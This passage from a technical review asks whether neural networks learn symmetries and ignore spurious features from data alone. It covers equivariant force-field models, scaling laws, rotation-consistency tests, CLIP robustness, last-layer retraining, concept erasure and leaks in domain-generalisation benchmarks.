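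Abbott and colleagues compared MACE, an equivariant network, with their own group's PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry and learns it from randomly rotated training structures. They fitted each model to a single 64-atom arrangement of gold and tested it on 99 others. The models predicted part of the description of gold's electrons, with components up to order 6. MACE generalised only on the orders that its features represented directly. On higher orders, it often did no better than predicting zero or could not fit even the training structure. PET generalised on every order, except in its smallest version with the standard output layers.

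The problem was the cutoff, because a version of MACE with enough orders also generalised, though it was slower than any of the PET models. Simplifying a network with a built-in symmetry to save time may exclude the right answer as well as wrong ones.

### Accuracy for a given amount of computing

Researchers often find that a network's error falls with the amount of computing used to train it, *C*, according to a power law:

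L(C) = F / C^γ

If built-in symmetry only lowers *F*, it reduces the error by the same factor at every scale. If it also raises the exponent γ, its advantage grows with scale.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, measured both numbers for simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. This is a different task from predicting atomic forces, but it has the same rotational symmetry. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for training. The best fits were

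ordinary: L(C) = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L(C) = 0.14 / C^0.236

On these fits, the ordinary model's error was 2.3 times the equivariant model's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. If extended, the lines would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the budget that Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of the time. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap, so the data fit a constant advantage, with no crossing, equally well.

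Augmentation made up for a shortage of data but did not remove this advantage in compute. With a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations and thousands of passes over a small data set, the ordinary transformer fell far behind the equivariant one. Adding randomly transformed copies of the data closed the gap. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

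Counting operations may overstate the equivariant model's advantage. On the fitted curve, the ordinary model would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But models with the same nominal operation count differed up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently, so a slow implementation could cancel most of that advantage.

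In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the scaling exponents themselves differed. The last column of the table is calculated from each exponent γ, since halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much computing.

| Network | Built-in rotational symmetry | Exponent γ | Extra computing needed to halve the error |
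|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | No | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN, which uses vectors | Yes | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | Yes | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN, which uses higher-order angular patterns | Yes | 0.403 | 6 times |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same order when they measured training time instead of operations. They conclude that designers should not rely on a model to learn symmetry on its own, especially at large scale.

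Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results better support a narrower conclusion, that much of the benefit seems to come from describing the geometry in more detail. Three of the four networks have built-in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, and the lowest is only slightly above that of the ordinary network. Raising the highest angular order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although both versions had the symmetry. The ordinary network was also a fairly basic competitor, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers, which became unstable to train at scale.

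Augmentation worked less well here than in the rigid-body experiment. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data, adding rotated copies stopped the ordinary network from overfitting and restored its exponent to about 0.14, but did not raise it further. eSEN's lead therefore kept growing with compute.

### Penalties for breaking the symmetry

A designer can also leave the architecture unconstrained and penalise the network when it breaks the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried this by adding the average loss on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule:

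L(f(x), y) + (1/5) · Σ L(f(gᵢx), gᵢy)

Here gᵢ is a random rotation, applied to both the molecule *x* and the correct answer *y*. They acknowledge that the penalty works like augmentation. Each molecule took six calculations instead of one, and the exponent relating error to compute stayed the same. The network therefore needed about six times as much compute to reach the same error. With the same amount of compute, its error was about 29% higher, since 6^0.142 ≈ 1.29.

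A different penalty did better. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, introduced TransIP, a transformer that turns a molecule *m* into an internal representation f(m). During training, a small second network *T* receives a rotation *g* and f(m) and tries to predict the representation of the rotated molecule. The penalty is

‖f(gm) − T(g, f(m))‖²

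so the transformer learns representations that change predictably when the molecule turns. The table compares the largest TransIP model with equivariant models on molecules whose compositions did not appear in training. Energy errors are in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom and force errors in meV per ångström.

| Model | Energy error | Force error |
|---|---|---|
| TransIP, large | 1.60 | 14.7 |
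| eSEN, small | 1.89 | 11.1 |
| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 9.0 |
| eSEN, medium | 1.32 | 6.8 |

Elhag and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair when TransIP is compared with the small eSEN model. The large TransIP model also processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN. But its force errors were more than 60% higher than GemNet-OC's and more than twice those of the medium eSEN.

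Some invariance was also built into TransIP. For the models in the table, Elhag and colleagues added the distances between atoms to the input, and rotation doesn't change those distances. The penalty alone would not guarantee an invariant energy. If *f* copied the atoms' coordinates and *T* rotated them, the penalty would be zero, but the layer that converts the representation into an energy could still predict different energies for different orientations.

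In shorter training runs, TransIP had lower force errors than the same transformer with ordinary augmentation. With four million molecules, the errors were 147 for TransIP and 180 for augmentation in the small models, and 58 and 485 in the large ones. It is strange that augmentation worked so much worse in a larger model, and poor training may explain part of that gap.

### Sixty-four models, rotated

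A model can have low average errors and still make inconsistent predictions for the same atoms in different orientations. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, checked for this in 64 pretrained models, all with high reported accuracy. For each of ten elements, they applied eight random rotations to a 13-atom cluster and compared the predictions. The test doesn't require knowing the correct values, because any change in energy, or any force that doesn't rotate with the cluster, must be an error.

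Let d_E be the average change in energy, in meV, and d_F the average mismatch in the forces, in meV per ångström. The score is

S = e^−(d_E + d_F)

and each model's final score is its average over the ten elements. The scale is very strict:

| Combined inconsistency, d_E + d_F | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.000 |
| 800 | 0.000 |

Most models with built-in rotational symmetry, including the MACE family, scored above 0.98, and many scored 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which have to learn the symmetry, all scored 0.000. This shows that their symmetry was imperfect, but the inconsistency could have been 8 or 800. An inconsistency of 8 would be smaller than the ordinary force errors of GemNet-OC and TransIP in the previous table. The comparison is rough because those errors come from different structures, but it shows that a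 model can score zero without being badly wrong.

Built-in symmetry did not always produce a high score. Two versions of EquiformerV2, a network designed to be equivariant, scored 0.05 and 0.02. This may be because such networks compute some steps on a finite grid of directions, which a rotation does not generally map onto itself. Rounding also lowers scores, and most of the 64 models used the less precise 32-bit numbers. Implementation can break a symmetry in the design, as it did in the language models that should have ignored the order of options.

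Mirror reflections also test learned symmetry, since several of the networks enforce rotations but not reflections. Hänseroth and Dreßler measured how much the predicted stress in a crystal changed when they replaced the crystal with its mirror image. Some models without the built-in symmetry scored almost perfectly, and others scored close to zero. Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that large-scale pretraining can teach this symmetry, but not reliably, and that the size of the training set does not predict which models learn it. A low score can still mean a small error, because the unit of error was 0.1% of the stress. A score of 0.13 corresponds to a deviation of about 0.2% if every element gave the same result.

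They also suggest adding rotated copies to the training data as an easy way to raise low rotation scores. This may be optimistic, because PET already trains on randomly rotated structures and both PET models in the comparison still scored 0.000.

### Does the remaining error matter?

In Hänseroth and Dreßler's study, the only simulation that failed used a model with its rotational symmetry intact. They fine-tuned a small MACE model in three ways on 572 calculations for one material, then simulated a related sulphur crystal at 300 kelvin with the original and the three new versions. Three of the models completed 10,000 steps. With the fourth, the crystal's temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the model stopped producing valid positions at step 140. This model had the lowest force error of the four on held-out data from the fine-tuning material and still passed the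 rotation test, but it failed tests of other physical properties. The study did not run simulations with the models that had scored near zero for rotation, so it cannot show whether their inconsistency under rotation does any harm.

Abbott and colleagues looked for such harm in PET's predictions. They calculated how 7,184 molecules absorb and scatter light at different frequencies, and compared the resulting spectra with reference calculations. The average match was at least 0.994, where 1 is perfect. For one molecule, the match ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on its orientation. But averaging over orientations clearly improved only one of the poorly predicted spectra they checked. Abbott and colleagues think sensitivity to orientation is mostly a symptom of applying the model to molecules unlike those in its training data. If so, it could help identify unreliable predictions, because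 the poorly predicted spectra depended on orientation more than ten times as much as the good ones.

The error mattered more in predictions of how electrons are distributed in a molecule. Rotating the molecule typically changed the energy calculated from the prediction by at most about 1 meV, no more than the calculation's numerical noise. But it changed the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly the charge is spread, by about half the model's ordinary error.

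Scale reduced this problem but did not solve it. As PET grew from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters, the errors from broken symmetry in the finest angular components of the electron density fell to between a quarter and a third of their original size. Errors from other sources fell almost as much, so the symmetry errors were still at least half as large as the others. Users who need a more accurate model may also need it to be more exactly symmetric.

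PET's approximate symmetry may still be the better choice for many uses. One large PET model could process 14 times as many atoms at once as NequIP-L, an equivariant competitor, on the same graphics processor. Built-in symmetry is unnecessary in practice for those uses, because leaving it out does little harm, but an engineer who needs a guarantee for every orientation still has to enforce the symmetry.

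### What web photographs contain

The best-known evidence that scale makes image models robust comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP stayed much more accurate than earlier models when researchers replaced ordinary photographs with sketches or other unusual images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of this robustness: the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function. Diversity was the main cause, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. Bouchacourt and colleagues' study of ImageNet also found that the data mattered most.

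Web images that closely resemble the test images may explain some of the benefit of diverse training data, but they do not explain all of CLIP's robustness. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed images from LAION, a public collection of web images, until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests, but its overall accuracy stayed high.

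Removing the closest matches to a set of test sketches still left many other sketches in the training data, however, so models continued to see varied styles. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles instead. They built one training set of natural photographs and another of renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and tested each model on the style it had not seen. Much of CLIP's usual performance depended on having examples of the test style in its training data. They concluded that web-scale training had made the old problem of generalising to new styles look solved when it was not.

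This experiment is more relevant to the limit claim because it made style nearly constant while keeping the training set large. In the full collection, the information that a sketched dog and a photographed dog belong together came from the similar captions that many people had given both kinds of picture.

Unusual poses are harder to assess because the training data of the most capable models are not public. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed people and models images of objects in positions they rarely appear in. People recognised them well if they had enough time. Most of the vision networks and vision-language models were much less reliable than on ordinary poses, but Gemini 1.5, now several generations old, was an exception. Its success shows that a general model can handle such images without a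 specialised rotation-invariant design, but not whether it had learned to ignore pose in general or had trained on enough objects seen from odd angles.

### More data of the same kind

A billion examples of red shapes provide no more information about blue shapes than a hundred do. A larger model might happen to prefer the right rule by default, but that preference would come from a different inductive bias, not from the additional examples.

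The scaling studies of atomic force models provide little evidence about this possibility, because they compare ways of learning from variation present in the training data, and none of them withheld a range of orientations. Wang's experiments did withhold orientations, and the ordinary models failed on them. But those models were tiny compared with models pretrained at web scale, so the result does not rule out a better default at much larger scale.

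Having the variation somewhere in the data is not always enough either. Web text contains lists in many different orders, yet the language models that Teng and colleagues tested changed some of their answers when the options were reordered. Most of those lists came without any sign that their order was irrelevant, and in a recipe or a ranking the order matters.

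## Can a trained model be corrected afterwards?

Developers who find a fault in a trained model may not want to pay to retrain it, or may no longer have the original data. They can instead apply a **post-hoc correction**, which changes the model, its internal representation or its outputs. What this can achieve depends on what the developers know. An exact formula for the change that should not matter can be enough to make the correction, but developers who know only the name of an unwanted feature also need data in which that feature varies.

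### Averaging over a mirror image

Some of the 64 atomic force models that Hänseroth and Dreßler compared predict different stresses for a crystal and its mirror image. To make the image, they inverted the position of every atom through the centre of the crystal's repeating cell, which is equivalent to a reflection followed by a half turn. The true stress is the same for both structures. If σ(R) is the predicted stress for a structure R, and PR is the inverted structure, the corrected prediction is

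σ̄(R) = ½ · [σ(R) + σ(PR)]

Inverting a structure twice restores it, so replacing R with PR only swaps the two terms. This is orbit averaging over a group of two transformations, applied after training.

The correction matters for simulations in which the cell can change shape. In the test crystal, mirror symmetry requires one shear component of the stress to be zero. If a model predicts a nonzero value, the cell's angles slowly drift. Averaging makes this component zero to machine precision but doubles the computation.

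The two shears cancel because the crystal's mirror planes make its inverted copy identical to the crystal turned by 180° about one of its axes. That turn reverses the sign of the shear. A model that handles rotations correctly but not reflections might predict a shear of 0.2 for the crystal. It must then predict −0.2 for the copy, and the average is zero. If a model has learned rotations only approximately, as PET has, the average is still exactly invariant to inversion, but the two shears may not cancel completely.

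Averaging does not make the rest of the stress correct. It also can't do much harm, because the correct stress *t* is the same for both structures. If the two predictions are *a* and *b*, then

‖½(a + b) − t‖ ≤ ½‖a − t‖ + ½‖b − t‖

so the error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors.

This correction gives a trained model an exact invariance without new data, so it is another counterexample to the strong form of the limit claim. Someone had to know from physics that inversion leaves the stress unchanged.

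### Retraining only the last layer

No formula can change the background of a waterbird photo from a lake to a forest, so correcting a model that relies on backgrounds takes examples, though possibly not many. An image classifier's earlier layers compute features of the image, and its last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of those features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the earlier layers of a trained network and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of class and spurious feature was equally common. For the Waterbirds dataset, that meant as many waterbirds on land as on water.

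On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that retrains the whole network and needs background labels for all the training images. On CelebA, where the task was recognising blond hair, accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. These averages weight each combination by how often it occurs in training, where the spurious feature usually predicts the label.

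The method works because ordinary training has already produced features for the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched backgrounds. It scored 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the same grey images.

Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images with a 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks got every mismatched image wrong. Yet a new last layer could identify the object in the bottom half with high accuracy when that object was a handwritten 7 or 9, or a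 coat or dress. It could not do so reliably for a car or truck, unless about 1% of the training images had been mismatched. When the halves always matched and the bottom half was much harder to recognise, the network had apparently not learned enough about the bottom half for a new last layer to use.

Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on features that a network represents weakly. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with their natural textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

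The retraining images must include some that break the spurious correlation. The last layer is a linear model, so if every bird appears against its usual background, how much the layer relies on the bird or the background depends on the scale of the features, as in the minimal example of shape and colour. The problem is worse when a feature never varies. For example, if all the available photographs show daylight, there are no night-time photographs to balance against them.

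Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer on held-out images sharply raised accuracy on the worst group when those images were better balanced across groups than the training set, but brought no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same. This conflicts with some earlier reports that retraining helps even when the new examples are as unbalanced as the old ones, which would mean that the correction needs no extra information. Their experiments also did not support their initial suspicion that the benefit came from using images the network had not trained on.

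Hill and colleagues also explain why one method, AFR, succeeds without balanced examples. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

with an adjustment for the size of the class. Here *p* is the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer, and γ is a setting the engineer chooses. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 86 times as much as one with p = 0.99. The examples that a background-reliant model gets wrong are mostly those with unusual backgrounds, so AFR balances the groups without identifying them.

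In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer re-training with balanced examples on medical data. They found that it could raise accuracy for the worst-performing group, but that the corrected models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Erasing a concept

Concept removal tries to delete the unwanted feature from the model's internal representation, so that later layers cannot use it. The simplest version finds a direction *v*, of length 1, that represents the concept, and subtracts the part of each representation *z* that lies along it:

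Pz = z − (v · z)v

Suppose a model that reads CVs represents each person by two numbers. The first is positive for accountants and negative for teachers, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. Projecting out the direction v = (0, 1) sets the second number to zero and leaves the first unchanged, so the result is exactly invariant to gender.

In practice, an engineer has to estimate *v*. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the representation, and use the probe's direction. For example, four people might have the representations (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −1). The direction (0, 1) classifies everyone's gender correctly with a margin of 1, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest person. The slanted direction (1, 1)/√2 also classifies everyone correctly, but with a larger margin of 1.41. Training that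 favours large margins therefore selects the slanted direction, which mixes profession with gender.

| Person | Original | After erasing gender alone | After erasing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male accountant | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Male accountant | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Female accountant | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Female teacher | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

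Before the correction, a classifier that used only the first number was unaffected by gender and classified everyone correctly. After the probe-based correction, it misclassifies one male accountant as a teacher and has no basis for classifying two other people. Gender still affects the result, so an engineer might erase a second direction. Since all the remaining points lie on one line, that can move every point to (0, 0).

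*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that using a probe to find and project out a concept can corrupt the task features, even under conditions that should favour the method. The proof assumes that separate parts of the representation hold the task and the concept, and that the concept's part is enough to predict the concept perfectly. If the task features also separate the concept's two values among the examples nearest the boundary, a maximum-margin probe gives those features some weight. The first projection then mixes the task features with the concept features or damages the task features directly. Further projections keep shrinking the representation, and enough of them can destroy all its information.

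The experiments did not rely on these assumptions. They started with text classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a successful removal should have changed nothing. On an artificial task, repeated projection eventually reduced every classifier to 50% accuracy, the level of random guessing. This happened sooner when the task and the concept were more strongly correlated. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never", accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero.

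Stopping early did not avoid the damage. In the artificial task, where the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall after several projections. By then, changing the concept in a sentence already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the correction.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network so that a probe cannot detect the concept. This reduced the network's reliance on the concept in the contradiction task, though much of that reliance remained, and there was no significant reduction on two sets of tweets. Making the probe fail is also a poor training goal, because if the task label and the concept agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from the task features alone, even after a perfect removal.

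### Removal without a probe

Newer methods calculate the direction from covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain the condition that these methods satisfy. With *x* for the representation and *z* now for the concept, no linear classifier can predict the concept from P*x* if

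P · Cov(x, z) = 0

An earlier method, LEACE, meets this condition while changing the representation as little as possible. Holstege and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, also keeps the covariance with the task label *y* unchanged:

P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

A representation can hide a concept from linear classifiers without being invariant to it. Suppose the profession and gender numbers are each 1 or −1 equally often, and they agree for 75% of people. The covariance with gender then points along (0.5, 1), which has a profession component, and the covariance with profession points along (1, 0.5). P must send the first direction to zero and leave the second unchanged, which determines it completely. It sends (1, 1) to (0.67, 0.33) and (1, −1) to (2, 1). The covariance with gender is exactly zero across the whole data set, but changing only an accountant's gender, from (1, 1) to (1, −1), triples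 both output numbers.

Stronger correlations make removal harder. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a bound for any linear map that removes one direction and preserves another. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the map must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

Simply projecting out the unwanted direction avoids the stretching but leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other direction's squared length. The table applies both formulas to the profession and gender example.

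| How often profession and gender agree | ρ | Squared length left by simple projection | Minimum stretch if the task direction is preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 36% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 0.994 | 1.1% | 9.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0% | Impossible |

Stretching also magnifies any noise or estimation error in the representation. In the last row, the two covariances are identical, so SPLICE would have to both remove and keep the same direction. Holstege and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assumption.

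These methods cannot estimate how a model represents a concept that never varies in the data. If every photograph shows daylight, a probe has only one class to learn, and the covariance between the representation and the lighting is zero. Every P satisfies the condition P · 0 = 0, so LEACE, which makes the smallest change that meets the condition, changes nothing. An engineer could instead pass some night photographs through the daylight-trained model and look for a direction that separates them from the daytime ones. The night photographs would not need sign labels, but they would supply the variation that the original data lacked.

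### Methods that need no group labels

Most corrections for spurious features need group labels, which record each example's class and its value for the spurious feature. Of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compared, only CFKD does not need them, because it relies on a teacher instead. Among newer methods, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) needs group labels only for a limited number of validation examples, and others need none.

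*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a trained model's mistakes to find shortcuts. If the model misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, the method looks for features that the image shares with real landbirds and that lead to the same answer. It treats these features as a shortcut and retrains the last layer so that they no longer predict the class. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA.

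The mistakes came from half of the validation set, which the model had not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues used the training images instead, Waterbirds accuracy hardly improved, because the model already classified most of them correctly. The method therefore needs new examples in which the shortcut fails. If the validation images had the same perfect correlation between shortcut and label as the training images, none of the model's mistakes would reveal the shortcut.

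Nilesh Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses only the training set. A network tends to classify typical examples by a shared rule and fit the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions for the exceptions more fragile. To find these exceptions, Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and notes which predictions change. Using them to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. No one has to label the backgrounds, but the training set must contain some birds on mismatched backgrounds, as do 240 of the 4,795 training images in the standard version.

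Both methods also assume that the model's main rule is wrong. In the colour world of Lin and colleagues, colour is the stable feature, and an ordinary model that relies on it makes mistakes when colour and label disagree. Using those mistakes to correct the model would probably push it towards shape, as EIIL did. The benchmarks do not reveal this weakness because their designers chose data in which the dominant shortcut is spurious.

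### When removal reduces accuracy

Even completely removing a spurious feature can make a model less accurate. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows why with a linear model that never receives the feature. The correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

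Without *s*, the minimum-norm solution is 2z₁, which ignores z₂ because z₂ was zero in training. With *s*, the solution is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α = 2, this solution is correct everywhere, so removing the spurious feature introduces an error. If α = −2, the solution gives z₂ the wrong sign, so removal helps. The training example is the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from it whether removal will help.

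Khani and Liang found small losses in accuracy in real tasks with few labelled examples. Accuracy at detecting lipstick in CelebA photographs fell from 83.5% to 82.5% when the model could no longer use whether the person wore earrings. Accuracy changed much more within subgroups, rising from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick and falling from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In the same task, a model without access to hair colour became more sensitive to earrings.

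Khani and Liang recovered much of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They used the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the feature on both the new and original labels. The new model's accuracy on the lipstick task was 83.2%, and changing the earrings feature could not affect its answers. In the linear example with α = 2, the first model would give the label 2 to an unlabelled case with z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1 and s = 2, and the new model could learn the correct weight on z₂ from that label.

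## What evidence would support or refute the limit?

A decisive test of the claimed limit needs a feature that was constant, or perfectly correlated with the label, in everything the model learned from, including any pretraining data. The experimenters must verify this, then change only that feature. Mishra and Lone's comparison of day and night road signs doesn't meet this standard, because lighting was probably not the only difference.

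The test should measure how often the model's answers change, as well as how often they are right. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate both before and after the experimenters dim its test images. If it gets the same images wrong both times, its answers may not have changed at all. If it gets entirely different images wrong, 40% of its answers have changed.

### How tuning can reveal the answer

Every training method has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and that choice can add information that the training data lack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured this effect in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* using DomainBed, a system for comparing methods that learn from several environments and are then tested on a new one. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections. For each method and test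 environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and used three different ways to pick the best combination. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

| Images used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven collections: ordinary training | All seven collections: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
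| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

IRM beat ordinary training on the coloured digits by almost 12 percentage points when the researchers tuned both methods on the test environment, but had no advantage when they tuned both on data like the training data. Choosing one of 20 trained models conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. That is enough to convey whether to classify by shape or by colour, which takes only one bit.

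No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven collections, however the researchers chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added that other methods might still do better if implemented as carefully. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) goes further, concluding from DomainBed that the gains reported earlier came largely from inconsistent evaluation. It likewise compares nine methods that combine several kinds of input, using the same data splits and rules for choosing settings for all of them.

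Tuning one model for several test environments at once reduces the leak of test information but doesn't eliminate it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, using photographs grouped by background. Tuning on test images raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each environment had its own settings, and by 0.72 points when three environments shared them. An experiment testing the claimed limit should tune only on data that resemble the training set.

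### Variation hidden in pretraining

Pretraining can supply the missing variation before the experiment begins. Except on its digit datasets, DomainBed tested networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues measured how much this mattered on OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. Training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy in unfamiliar styles, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Most of the performance therefore seems to have come from ImageNet rather than the environments the methods were supposed to learn from.

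With a network pretrained on images without labels, training the whole network worked better, at 57.3% against 43.4%. The paper recommends either this kind of pretraining or none. Only the option without pretraining is safe for testing the limit, because unlabelled photographs can still vary the feature, and this kind of pretraining usually trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, which is a way of teaching invariance.

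The problem is greater with models trained on web images. Blur and noise were a standard test of robustness, but *LAION-C* (2025) points out that web collections already contain blurred and noisy pictures, and it offers six artificial distortions instead. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues divided the images in five DomainBed collections by how closely a pretrained model already matched each one to its correct label. The best single method they tested scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. The greater difficulty of the poorly matched images explains only part of this drop. A model trained on examples from the test environments also did worse on them, falling from 91.0% to 75.8%, but its lead over the best method grew from 6.3 to 18.7 points.

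Making a pretrained model forget a variation is not a reliable substitute for never having shown it. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, trained CLIP to forget a collection of drawings, paintings and other images. Its accuracy on quick doodles fell from 12.1% to 0.3%, but on clip art it fell only from 64.3% to 53.0%. Average accuracy on 33 other collections also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. The forgetting was incomplete and damaged other abilities, so a later failure could come from the forgetting or from the damage. Filtering the images before pretraining, as in the experiments that removed whole visual styles, is a cleaner test.

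The cleanest test is to train a network from random weights on images whose contents the experimenters know. This can be done with more than toy images. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a network from scratch on 2.4 million images from documented sources. On a 100-class task, it was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on 400 million images.

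### Leaks in the preparation

Even a network trained from scratch can receive information from the way its images are routinely prepared. Feuer and colleagues randomly changed the colours of their training images and turned some of them grey, so their experiments could not test whether invariance to colour arises without variation in colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did the same with the photographs in DomainBed. They call such augmentation "feature removal" and used none on the digits, where they already knew which features would carry over to the test.

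The way inputs are encoded can also bring in information from outside the training data. Aguilar and colleagues' network could extend a sine wave beyond its training range only when its inputs were already periodic. Less obviously, DomainBed rescales photographs using the average colours of ImageNet, which adds a few numbers from outside the training set.

A designer who knows the spurious feature can add outside information in several ways at once. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. One pretrained model located the bird, a second cut it out and a third painted the new scene. The prompts for these scenes also supplied the background labels for the new images. This may be good engineering, but it cannot show what a network would have learned from the original photographs alone.

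### Do common benchmarks test spurious features?

A benchmark can avoid all these leaks and still fail to test for spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. If most patients with collapsed lungs at a second hospital also have tubes, the model will score well there and appear robust, although it would miss untreated patients.

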